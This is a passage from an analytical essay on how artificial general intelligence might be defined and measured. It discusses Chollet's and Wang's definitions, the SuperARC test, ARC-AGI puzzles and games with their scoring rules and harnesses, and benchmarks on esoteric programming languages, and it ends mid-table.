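- **Experience**, E. At each step of training, find how much the new data could reduce what is missing, H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data). Add up the steps and divide by H(S).
- **Generalisation difficulty**, GD = H(S | T, system at the start) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. This is the share of the solution that T and the original system together still lack.

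The system's intelligence is then

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required skill, ω is the value people place on reaching it, C is a course of training that gets the system to that skill, and Pr(C) is the probability of C. In words, a system is intelligent if it reaches useful skills on tasks that need a lot of generalisation, after starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information.

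Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short program, "true if above zero", fits both. If a new point at −0.1 is also "true", this program gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a system which always produces the simplest program to fit its past data will do well only on tasks with no generalisation difficulty. This is compatible with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, because they prefer the simplest account of the environment, while Chollet warns against the simplest behaviour that would have worked so far.

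Nobody can calculate this formula exactly either, because H is the same quantity as K. Chollet hopes researchers will find computable approximations, and does not claim to have found the "one true" definition. For now, the formula is mainly useful as a list of what a tester should control for.

### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose systems A and B both learn an invented way of writing numbers, and each then reads 90% of new numbers correctly. A needed 10 examples and B needed 10,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but A would be a thousand times as efficient if we counted only examples. Under Chollet's formula, the result also depends on what each system knew at the start and what it could have learned from the examples. The table assumes one course of training for each system and leaves out ω and θ, which are the same for both.

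| Case | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starts with half the solution and learns quickly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B starts with half the solution and learns slowly | 0.5 | about 500 | 0.4 | about 0.0008 |
| A starts with nearly all of the solution | 0.98 | 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |
| B learns quickly, but most of its examples are repeats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

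In the first two cases, each example contains 5% of the solution. A learns all of it, so its 10 examples supply the missing half. B learns about a thousandth of what each example contains, so nearly the same 5% is still new to it the next time. Chollet counts that information again each time, so B's experience adds up to roughly 500, and A scores about 500 times higher.

The last two cases reverse the ranking. A's developer has built in 98% of the solution, so A has at most 2% left to work out. B's examples are mostly repeats, which add nothing to the experience of a fast learner. B scores at least 20 times higher than A, although it still used a thousand times as many examples. Outsiders usually cannot fill in the column for priors for commercial models, because developers keep their training data secret.

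### What counts as outside the training data

The phrase "outside its training data" covers several kinds of novelty, which card games can illustrate. Whist with fruits in place of the four suits has a new surface form, but the game is the same. A game that uses the trumps of whist and the sets and runs of rummy is a new combination of known parts. A game in which the lowest card wins after every red trick has a new rule. Bluffing would be a new concept to someone who had only played with all the cards face up, and learning that concept would make many strategies much easier to describe.

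These kinds have no sharp boundaries, since any rule is a combination of old parts if the parts are small enough. The important difference is how much someone would have to add to what the system already has, which is the idea behind Chollet's H(S | x). A few words are enough to explain that the suits have been renamed, but it would take far more to explain good play in a game of bluff to a system that lacks the concept of bluffing.

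A tester can check whether a model relies on surface form without seeing its training data, by giving it the same problems in their usual form and in many random disguises. A lower score on the disguised versions suggests that the model relied on the familiar wording. Equal scores show that the wording did not matter, but the model may still have memorised the underlying problems. The same doubt applies to tests that pose familiar problems in an obscure programming language.

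A tester can test new combinations by first checking that the model handles each part, then drawing combinations at random from a set too large for any training run to cover. Chollet points out that when a test generates new game levels, developers who have the generating program can produce as much practice material as they like. The tester therefore has to keep both the generator and the questions private.

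To test a model on new rules, a tester could wait until the developer has fixed the model's weights, then toss a coin for each run to decide whether high or low cards win. If the model follows whichever rule its examples demonstrate, and performs at chance without examples, it must have learned the rule during the test, because prior knowledge can't favour both rules at once. The model may still have seen a similar rule before, so the test shows only that it had to learn which one applied.

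If a model's training data is secret, nobody outside the developer can establish that a concept was new to the model. A search of the published literature can show that the concept was new to the public, but the developer may have trained the model on private documents or on text that other models generated. The best evidence would come from a developer who removed a concept from the training data, published the remaining data, and then tested whether the model could arrive at the concept by itself. Critics could still argue about whether related ideas in the remaining text had revealed it.

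### Learning that ends with the session

Chollet's formula counts what a model learns from its prompt as learning, even if the model retains none of it after the session. For simplicity, he assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in priors and nothing learned from earlier tasks, but he says the framework could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, including those that take years to learn, such as surgery or the violin. A system that forgets what it learned after each session could acquire only skills that fit into one session. It would also have to relearn a skill in every session where it used it. If it needs 10 examples to learn an office's filing rules, it will need 1,000 over 100 sessions, whereas a new employee needs 10. Chollet's formula does not penalize this relearning, because it counts each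 task only once.

A harness that saves good notes would remove most of the work of relearning filing rules. Notes may not be enough for a skill that people find hard to put into words. Learning within a session is therefore real learning, but it isn't enough for AGI under ARC Prize's definition unless the system can also build on it over months.

### Objections to the definition

One objection is based on the "no free lunch" theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on average, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't weight all environments equally. This answers the objection, but their measure then depends on the weights chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the link between intelligence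 and good decisions in many environments.

Chollet gives up the idea of a universal intelligence. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He therefore defines generality as the range of tasks within human experience. The theorem is a weak objection to AGI in this sense, since nobody expects an AGI to solve every mathematically possible problem.

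Chollet accepts that this reply builds human strengths into the standard, and he wants tests to list the knowledge they assume, which should be close to what people have from birth. He uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology whose main elements are objects that persist, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. A fair test would avoid language, arrows and pictures of cats, because people have to learn what these mean.

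A modern language model has far more prior knowledge than this kind of test assumes. In 2019, Chollet recommended against giving it to systems with more extensive priors. A model trained on much of the internet is such a system, so strictly speaking its score is not fairly comparable with a person's. Wordless puzzles reduce the problem, but only if the model has not trained on similar ones.

Defenders of language models can respond that people had a long training too, through evolution. If hundreds of millions of years of trial and error produced a baby's brain, it seems unfair to count a model's training data but not the baby's evolutionary history. Chollet replies that genes hold very little information from evolution, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Humans also share most of this innate knowledge with other primates, and it can't include skills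 such as chess or Python.

That answer is good for recent inventions but weaker for seeing and moving. It also leaves out childhood and school. An adult who learns a new number system from 10 examples has already spent years using the old one, and Chollet's formula would count what they learned as prior knowledge. He exempts learning strategies because he regards them as part of intelligence, but he admits that the line between strategies and knowledge is fluid. Training on the internet has presumably given models some of both, and researchers have no accepted way to separate them.

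The measure also has a problem with a system that already knows nearly everything. Generalisation difficulty can't exceed the share of the solution that the system lacks at the start, so as P approaches 1, the score on that task approaches zero, however well the system performs. A machine that could already do every existing job perfectly would score almost zero on those jobs by this measure, but very high by Legg and Hutter's.

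Chollet would accept this result, because he distinguishes skill from the intelligence that produces it. He also thinks measuring skill is appropriate when people only want the task done. An employer might not care how a machine acquired its skills until the work changed. The participants in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, take a sensible middle position. One of them doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. For AGI, it seems best to require both a high level of skill and the ability to learn skills it lacks.

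### Wang's limited resources

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has to act without all the facts and without enough time or memory to consider every option, so it relies on experience. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, adds that the system adapts to achieve its goals.

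He judges definitions by whether they are close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Definitions based on a list of solved problems don't fit ordinary usage well. A program that tries every possibility may solve a problem perfectly, but most people wouldn't call it intelligent. And when researchers define AI as solving problems that only people can solve, each success removes a problem from the list.

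The choice of definition also affects what "superintelligence" could mean. Wang argues that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may exceed people without any obvious limit. If it is instead a set of principles for adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, he argues, a machine could apply those principles with more power than a person, but people would still understand them.

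Legg and Hutter argue that the definition of intelligence should not include limits on resources. If every real system has such limits, they argue, mentioning them adds nothing, and if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to say that its vastly more powerful programs were not intelligent. They also note that nobody would rank a rat with human abilities above a person just because the rat's brain was smaller. Chollet takes a position in between, in which a tester could add penalties for computation, time, energy and risk to his formula.

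Other researchers often study one problem at a time by assuming that a system is short of some resources but has plenty of others. Wang argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that these problems are aspects of a single one and are better treated together. A published reply to his paper, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of his definition but suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or an expert intelligent. This seems right, since a system could adapt constantly and still achieve very little. Wang's definition also has no threshold or test, so it helps describe what kind of system an AGI would be but doesn't help decide whether someone has built one.

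### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, built a test on the mathematics of short programs and tried to remove people from the standard altogether. They gave language models 100 short strings of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each string. An answer that merely prints the string earns very little, and one that lists the positions of the 1s earns somewhat more. The full score is

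φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that do neither, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that print the string. Each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how simple the formulas are compared with the strings.

The highest-scoring language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 by listing positions every time. An older Gemini model printed every string and scored 0.008. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 scored zero because none of their formulas reproduced the strings. Members of the same team had developed a method that estimates complexity by combining very small programs, and it scored a perfect 1.000.

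That perfect score means little, because the team also used the method to measure complexity and writes that it excels "by design". The same row includes AIXI, the ideal agent that would maximise Legg and Hutter's measure, but no computer can run AIXI. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude from the other scores that newer models have become worse at basic reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the newer models attempted real formulas and got them wrong, when any model could have scored above zero by printing the strings. A coding agent could have run each formula and noticed the mistake. The results also predate Astra.

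The team left whole-number sequences out of the main score because models did much better on them, apparently by matching familiar sequences to memorised formulas. Comparing results on whole-number sequences with results on strings of 0s and 1s is a useful way to look for memorisation when the training data are secret, although a short series of whole numbers may also contain more clues to its rule than a short string of 0s and 1s.

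SuperARC rewards a compact description of data the model has already seen, which Chollet thinks is not enough for intelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues respond with a proof that compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. They accept that a system could do very well on SuperARC and still lack common sense or social intelligence. They do not necessarily expect people to do well on such tests, and they report no human scores for SuperARC. Most people might score close to zero, so a low score can't show that a model falls short of human ability.

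## ARC-AGI as a test of learning new tasks

In 2019 Chollet published his formula, which nobody can calculate, along with a set of puzzles as a practical test of the same idea. The puzzles, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, became ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation he later set up with Mike Knoop, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, a year later. In all three versions the player has to work out rules that nobody has explained.

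### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. An invented puzzle shows how the examples narrow down the possibilities:

1. In the first pair, a black grid has a green ring in the middle with one black cell inside it. In the second grid that cell is yellow. The rule might be to colour the centre of the grid, or the centre of anything green.
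2. In the next pair there is a green ring near a corner and a green horseshoe elsewhere. Only the cell inside the ring turns yellow, so both guesses were wrong.
3. In the last pair, a large blue ring surrounds six black cells, and all six turn yellow. The colour and size of the ring don't matter.
4. The test grid has a big red ring with a gap in it and a small closed ring inside. The solver should fill only the small one, because the gap leaves the rest of the space open to the outside.

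"Inside" is one of the few innate concepts that Chollet allows his tests to assume. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its puzzles may require applying several rules in sequence or inferring what a shape symbolizes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, states that people take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that more than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with between two and ten people attempting each one. The foundation concluded that people can solve all of the puzzles, but this doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

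For years, programs solved few ARC-AGI puzzles. In 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the top score reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. The 2025 winner scored 24% on a newer version, ARC-AGI-2.

By then ARC Prize suspected that the puzzles were no longer new to commercial models. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. A model trained that way has little left to learn during the test, even if it has never seen the actual questions. The foundation's evidence came from a prompt given to Google's Gemini 3, which contained only grids of numbers and did not name the test. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and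 6 magenta, which is the colour code ARC-AGI uses. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how many points the training added.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with a game that the player has to explore. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has some or all of seven actions (five keys, an undo and a click on a cell) and gets no instructions, not even what counts as winning. An invented first level might go like this:

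1. The frame shows a white block, a purple cross, an orange outline in a far corner and a grey bar along the top. The player presses each key once. Four of them move the block one step, the fifth does nothing, and the bar shrinks with every move, so it probably counts the moves left.
2. The outline looks like a destination. The player takes the block there, but it stops at the edge.
3. The player tries the cross instead, and the block turns orange as it passes over.
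4. The player returns to the outline. The orange block slides in and the level ends.

Someone who already knew the rules might need 12 moves, while a newcomer might take 20, using the extra eight to learn them. The second level could then add a wall and a second cross, so that the player has to combine the earlier discoveries with a new one. Real games get harder in this way. According to *Memento 3* (2026), the player can see only the area around the piece in the last level of ls20, a public game.

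The foundation built 135 such games. It published 25, keeps 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use largely different mechanics, so practising on the public set shouldn't help much. To check that two games were different, the designers considered whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is lenient. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 80 lines, the joint program has 120 lines instead of 200, which is only 40% shorter, so the games pass as distinct.

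Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two testers finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this rule, so as many as eight of the ten testers may have failed a given game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs of the public games that the average tester scored about 48% on the official scale.

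### How moves become a score

The scale compares the agent's moves with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. If the baseline is h moves and the agent takes a moves, the level score is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, and *Memento 3* writes the rule that way too.)

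If the baseline for a level is 20 moves and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 25%. Without the square, it would score 50%, which the foundation thought too generous for such inefficient play.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last and add up to 21. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so playing the early levels very well can't make up for failing to complete later ones.

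| Agent | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Finishes all six levels with twice the human moves | 25% |
| Does the same but fails the last level | 15/21 × 25% = 17.9% |
| Matches the human baseline on three levels, then gets stuck | 6/21 = 28.6% |

The agent that never gets past the halfway point scores higher than the one that slowly finishes the whole game. The total score therefore combines two different weaknesses, failing to finish and being slow, and a reader needs the results for each level to tell them apart.

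To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since the level would have been worth at most 4% by then. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that would have understood the second level with more moves also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight.

This rule counts only moves, so a model can reason at any length between moves or simulate the game in code. This matters because the foundation defines AGI partly by efficiency. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people in moves, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 a game.

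### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The table gives the main results since then, grouped by whether the harness preserved the model's private reasoning between moves.

| Date (2026) | Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
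| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from results that ARC Prize announced on the 4th and that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises. That day the foundation also awarded the last Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-2, which required a score of 85%. Four teams passed that mark without internet access, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% on the private puzzles.

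OpenAI's score nearly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with both results on the easier public games. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and ranked OpenAI ahead. But the Opus 5 score was probably on the hidden games, because it reportedly quadrupled the record, and the record on those games was 7.8%. If so, the comparison favored OpenAI because its games were easier.

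### What each harness keeps

In the original official harness, a model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. The harness discarded the private reasoning behind each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 moves, so the harness could delete the start of that level before the model reached the end.

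OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The second, called compaction, summarized the oldest part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol also produced a sixth as much text, presumably because it no longer had to start over each time.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long conversations.

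The main argument for the Standard score is that it compares all models under the same conditions. Developers store reasoning differently, and nobody outside each company can inspect what it stores. With written notes, the tester can see everything that passes from one move to the next. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well with notes alone. The foundation argued in its technical report that future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding" to approach new tasks.

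But OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and trains its models to work with them, so letting a model keep its reasoning isn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet accepted this in his reply, which The Decoder reported. He said that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, and that differences between providers were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

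In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 98.4% at medium and 98.6% at maximum. This suggests that much of the extra effort in the Standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier reasoning, went into recovering old conclusions.

The adapter score is the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard score more narrowly measures how well a model learns when its only memory is what it has written down, which would matter to a customer whose software works this way. The leading model also depends on which score is used, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness even though Astra gets a perfect score with the adapter.

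Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness specifically for the test after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games, so the researchers deserve some of the credit for the improvement. The foundation gave a more extreme example by releasing a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

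Such help can be hard to spot. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) investigates why a specialised harness can beat a general one even when both give the model the same information about the games. Two of the main adaptations in the specialised harness are sorting observations by level and attempt, and letting the software decide when to restart a level. A designer who had never seen the games might not have thought of these adaptations, even though neither looks like cheating.

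### Astra's notes

ARC Prize was struck by how Astra kept track of the games. The model wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for the state of play and its plans. For the invented game above, such notes might be as short as "cross: W→O; exit iff O". A few lines like this can replace dozens of frames and let the model plan without using any moves.

Other successful systems do something similar because their designers told them to. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a program, check its predictions against what had happened, and use the program to plan. Their 99% is for the public games only, and a second model replayed any game on which the first scored below 80. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's paper prize for an approach that gives a model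 the full history of a game and lets it search that history with code.

Astra seems to have arrived at the method with much less prompting, which is better evidence of general ability than the same method in a specialised harness. OpenAI may still have trained the model on tasks that reward this kind of note-taking. Notes are also an imperfect guide to how a model chose its moves, since it may have relied on reasoning it never wrote down.

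### How the offline entries work

The competition has stricter conditions than the tests of commercial models. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and run their systems without internet access, which rules out calling GPT or Claude. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 entrants get nine hours on one graphics processor, while self-reported systems have unlimited time on the public games. Scores from the two settings are not directly comparable.

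*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take about 350 gigabytes. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised components, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and then trained the model further to limit the loss in performance.

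Several copies of the model work on a grid puzzle separately. Each writes a program that should turn the first grid of every pair into the second, runs it on the examples and corrects it. Another agent then reviews the solutions and revises the proposed answers. On the invented ring puzzle, a program that filled the horseshoe would fail the second example, so the error would show up before the model answered.

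The agent tests a guess about a game's rules by making a short series of moves. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and consults them when its context window fills up. Its weights don't change while it plays, so everything it learns about a game is in the files and the current context. One submission used weights that Frieder had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning.

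The previous year's winner used a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, along with large amounts of synthetic training data and test-time training. The new approach depends much more on a general coding model, which suggests that better scores partly reflect broader ability. But Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, none decisive alone. People made those choices with the two tests in mind, so the score reflects their ingenuity as well as the model's ability.

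### Small models and symbolic programs

Some of the puzzles require very little general knowledge. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Frieder's model, and ARC Prize reports that it scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC starts with no training, learns from one puzzle at a time, and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

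In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned from the practice puzzles and from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Vakde chose ARC-AGI-1 because it requires so little prior knowledge, and says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the practice set. The evaluation puzzles are therefore new combinations of familiar concepts.

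In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger went further and used no neural networks. Their program searches for a short set of instructions that accounts for the examples, using hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing time each. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either system alone, so the two must solve partly different puzzles.

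None of these systems can hold a conversation or book a train ticket. A system can clearly score 45% on ARC-AGI-1 without anything like general intelligence, and Faisal reports that a model of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, has now reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The small systems may still be closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, because they start with so little and learn from so few examples. But their designers knew the format in advance and supplied part of the solution by building the systems around coloured grids.

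The small models did much worse on the harder puzzles in the second version of ARC-AGI. The Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's network both fell from about 45% on the first version to below 10% on the second. A narrow method can solve the simplest puzzles and fail on those that combine several rules, so the last 20% of a test may be more informative about a system than the first 50%.

### From a saturated score to AGI

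In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the games "the lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation", and says that real tasks make the same demands on agents. If that is right, a system that can't play the games probably lacks something it needs for real tasks. But success at the games wouldn't show that a system has everything it needs, because real jobs also involve other people, goals that change halfway through, and mistakes that show up only months later.

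Even the first half of this reasoning is less secure than it looked, because a low score can come from the harness or the way it presents the grid, as well as from the model. In March, the foundation took scores below 1% as a sign of how far models were from human learning. It also argued that neither perception nor the format of the requests was holding them back, because a model using the Duke harness had solved some games through the same interface. Four months later, OpenAI found that the harness had been discarding much of what the model had worked out. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well systems play.

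GPT-6 Astra's 100% result shows that it could learn the rules of short, unfamiliar games very efficiently. It used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, though that figure fits only its adapter runs. Copying known solutions can't explain this, because the games were hidden and differed from the public ones. The result counts against the foundation's claim in March that models' reasoning remained tied to the subjects they had trained on.

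A high score could still reflect practice, because a developer could commission thousands of games in the same style, just as developers could generate millions of grid puzzles. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. A fairer test of generality would use a different, unannounced format.

The games also provide little evidence about lasting learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether an agent that keeps a memory of earlier puzzles becomes cheaper to run on later ones. In early results with the Kimi K3.1 Pro model, one such agent saved about a third of the cost on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had already seen and about a tenth on ARC-AGI-3 games, but nothing on unseen puzzles and games. Its memory held solutions to particular tasks but apparently nothing that made it a better learner. People, by contrast,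 usually find a new puzzle game easier after playing many others. The tests were small, and a stronger model or a better way of storing lessons might improve the results.

The foundation now points to evidence from outside the test. According to Faisal, it believes the year's AI proofs in mathematics drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. This is plausible, but almost every measure of AI rose in 2026, so two of them rising together is weak evidence of a common cause. The evidence would be stronger if, among models of similar overall strength, those that played the games better were also better at research or office work.

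A saturated score therefore removes one good reason to deny that a system is AGI, which is that it can't learn a simple game as fast as a person can. The foundation's own definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so under that definition a saturated score may be necessary for AGI but isn't sufficient.

### The remaining gap and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize describes each version as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. That gap changes as AI improves, so the test must change too. Critics can fairly call this moving the goalposts. ARC Prize confirmed its plans for ARC-AGI-2 in the same post that announced OpenAI's success on ARC-AGI-1, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before a model reached 99.9% with an adapter, and its successor was soon on the way.

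The foundation had already warned in the 2024 post about o3 that a pass should not be read as AGI, which makes the charge less serious. It has also kept the same definition while changing the tests. Adding a second test after a system passes the first can be reasonable, but if no result could ever persuade the foundation that the gap had closed, its tests could only count against AGI.

The natural point to stop making new versions of ARC-AGI is when designers can no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and machines don't. The first three versions all fit this standard, since the foundation checked them with members of the public.

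ARC-AGI-4 may not test an ability that people normally share. The foundation aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, whereas the earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones. Most people invent small things, such as a new use for a kitchen tool or a house rule for a board game. If ARC-AGI-4 tests invention at that level and ordinary people can do it, it will measure another part of the gap between people and machines. If the tasks need ideas that only a few specialists would have, the foundation will have raised the human standard along with the difficulty, and failing the test would no longer show that a machine lacks an ability people normally share.

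## Programming in unfamiliar languages

To test whether a model can work outside its training distribution, a tester can take problems the model already solves in a common programming language and ask for solutions in a rare one. The problems stay the same, so a lower score should be due to the language. The tester can grade the answers by running them. This method works for any two Turing-complete languages, because each can compute anything the other can, given enough time and memory.

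### One sum in two languages

This Python program reads two digits typed side by side and prints their sum:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

This program does the same in Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993 as an exercise in building the smallest possible compiler:

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables or functions. A program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The angle brackets move the pointer, plus and minus change the current cell by one, the comma reads a character and the full stop prints one. The commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. If someone types 34, the program runs like this:

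1. `,>,` reads the characters into two cells. Computers store characters as numbers, so the cells hold 51 (for "3") and 52 (for "4").
2. `[<+>-]` moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, which leaves 103 and 0.
3. `++++++[<-------->-]` subtracts 8 six times. This leaves 55, the code for "7".
4. `<.` goes back to the first cell and prints it.

The Brainfuck program fails if the sum is 10 or more, because it can print only one digit. Handling longer or negative numbers takes much more code, which is built into Python.

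### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, ranging from printing "Hello World" to classic exercises in algorithms. Models must solve them in five esoteric languages, which people design as curiosities and hardly ever use for real work. Besides Brainfuck, these are Befunge-98, in which the program is a grid that the computer can read in four directions; Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count; Unlambda, which has functions but no variables; and Shakespeare, in which programs look like plays and the characters hold numbers. A model gets credit for a problem only if its program passes all six tests.

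The five models included GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received documentation for the language and was prompted in five ways. One method provided the documentation alone, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it, and two of these also used extra model calls to criticise or plan.

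GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, or nine of 80 problems. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. The solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. The original project page for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning".

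Some details of the experiment suggest that other problems contributed to the failures. The solved examples came from the same 80 problems, so a model that copied them would have solved three problems in each language, unless the software withheld an example when its own problem came up. Yet no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible text, such as headings and formatting marks, even when told to produce only invisible characters, and a single visible character was enough for the interpreter to reject the program. Failing to follow that instruction is a real weakness, but it isn't obviously a weakness in reasoning about programs.

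### The same problems with tools

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) gave the problems to six coding agents. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session per language. It could write files, run its programs any number of times, reuse earlier work and submit up to three answers per problem. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

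| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
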